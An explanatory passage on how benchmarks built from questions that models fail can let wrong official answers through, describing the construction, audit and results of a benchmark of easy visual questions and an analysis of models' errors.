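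This kind of selection also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed questions have a wrong official answer and models solve 80% of the other 95. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 5% to 21%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible official answers. Without a similar review of the rejected questions, it's impossible to say how many of these errors the selection let through.

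Humanity's First Exam has the opposite aim, testing whether models can reliably answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its builders still kept only questions that a model had failed, but the rule was lenient. Five models each tried a question four times, and one wrong answer out of the 20 was enough. A question that all five models get right 97% of the time would have a 46% chance of qualifying:

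1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.46

For each question that qualified, the researchers wrote variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout, and kept only those that had also caused at least one failure. Four people then answered each original question, and the researchers dropped it along with its variants unless at least three got it right. They audited the remaining 251 groups for ambiguous questions, wrong answers, grading problems and variants that had changed the task, and removed 115. Rejecting nearly half the groups after most people had answered the original questions correctly suggests that dataset builders who select questions that cause failures need to check the results carefully.

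The final test has 136 groups, each with four versions of a question. As in a contrast set, comparing a model's answers across versions can reveal that it is using the wrong rule, although the right answer need not change between them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each. Most of the 18 models tested came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the failures aren't limited to the models used to select them.

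Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause, and a second model gave the same cause in 84% of cases. Most errors came from misreading an image. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the tested model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise without noticing a detail the researchers had changed. Familiar wording was a misleading cue in these puzzles, and the same answers would have been correct on a benchmark that used the original versions.
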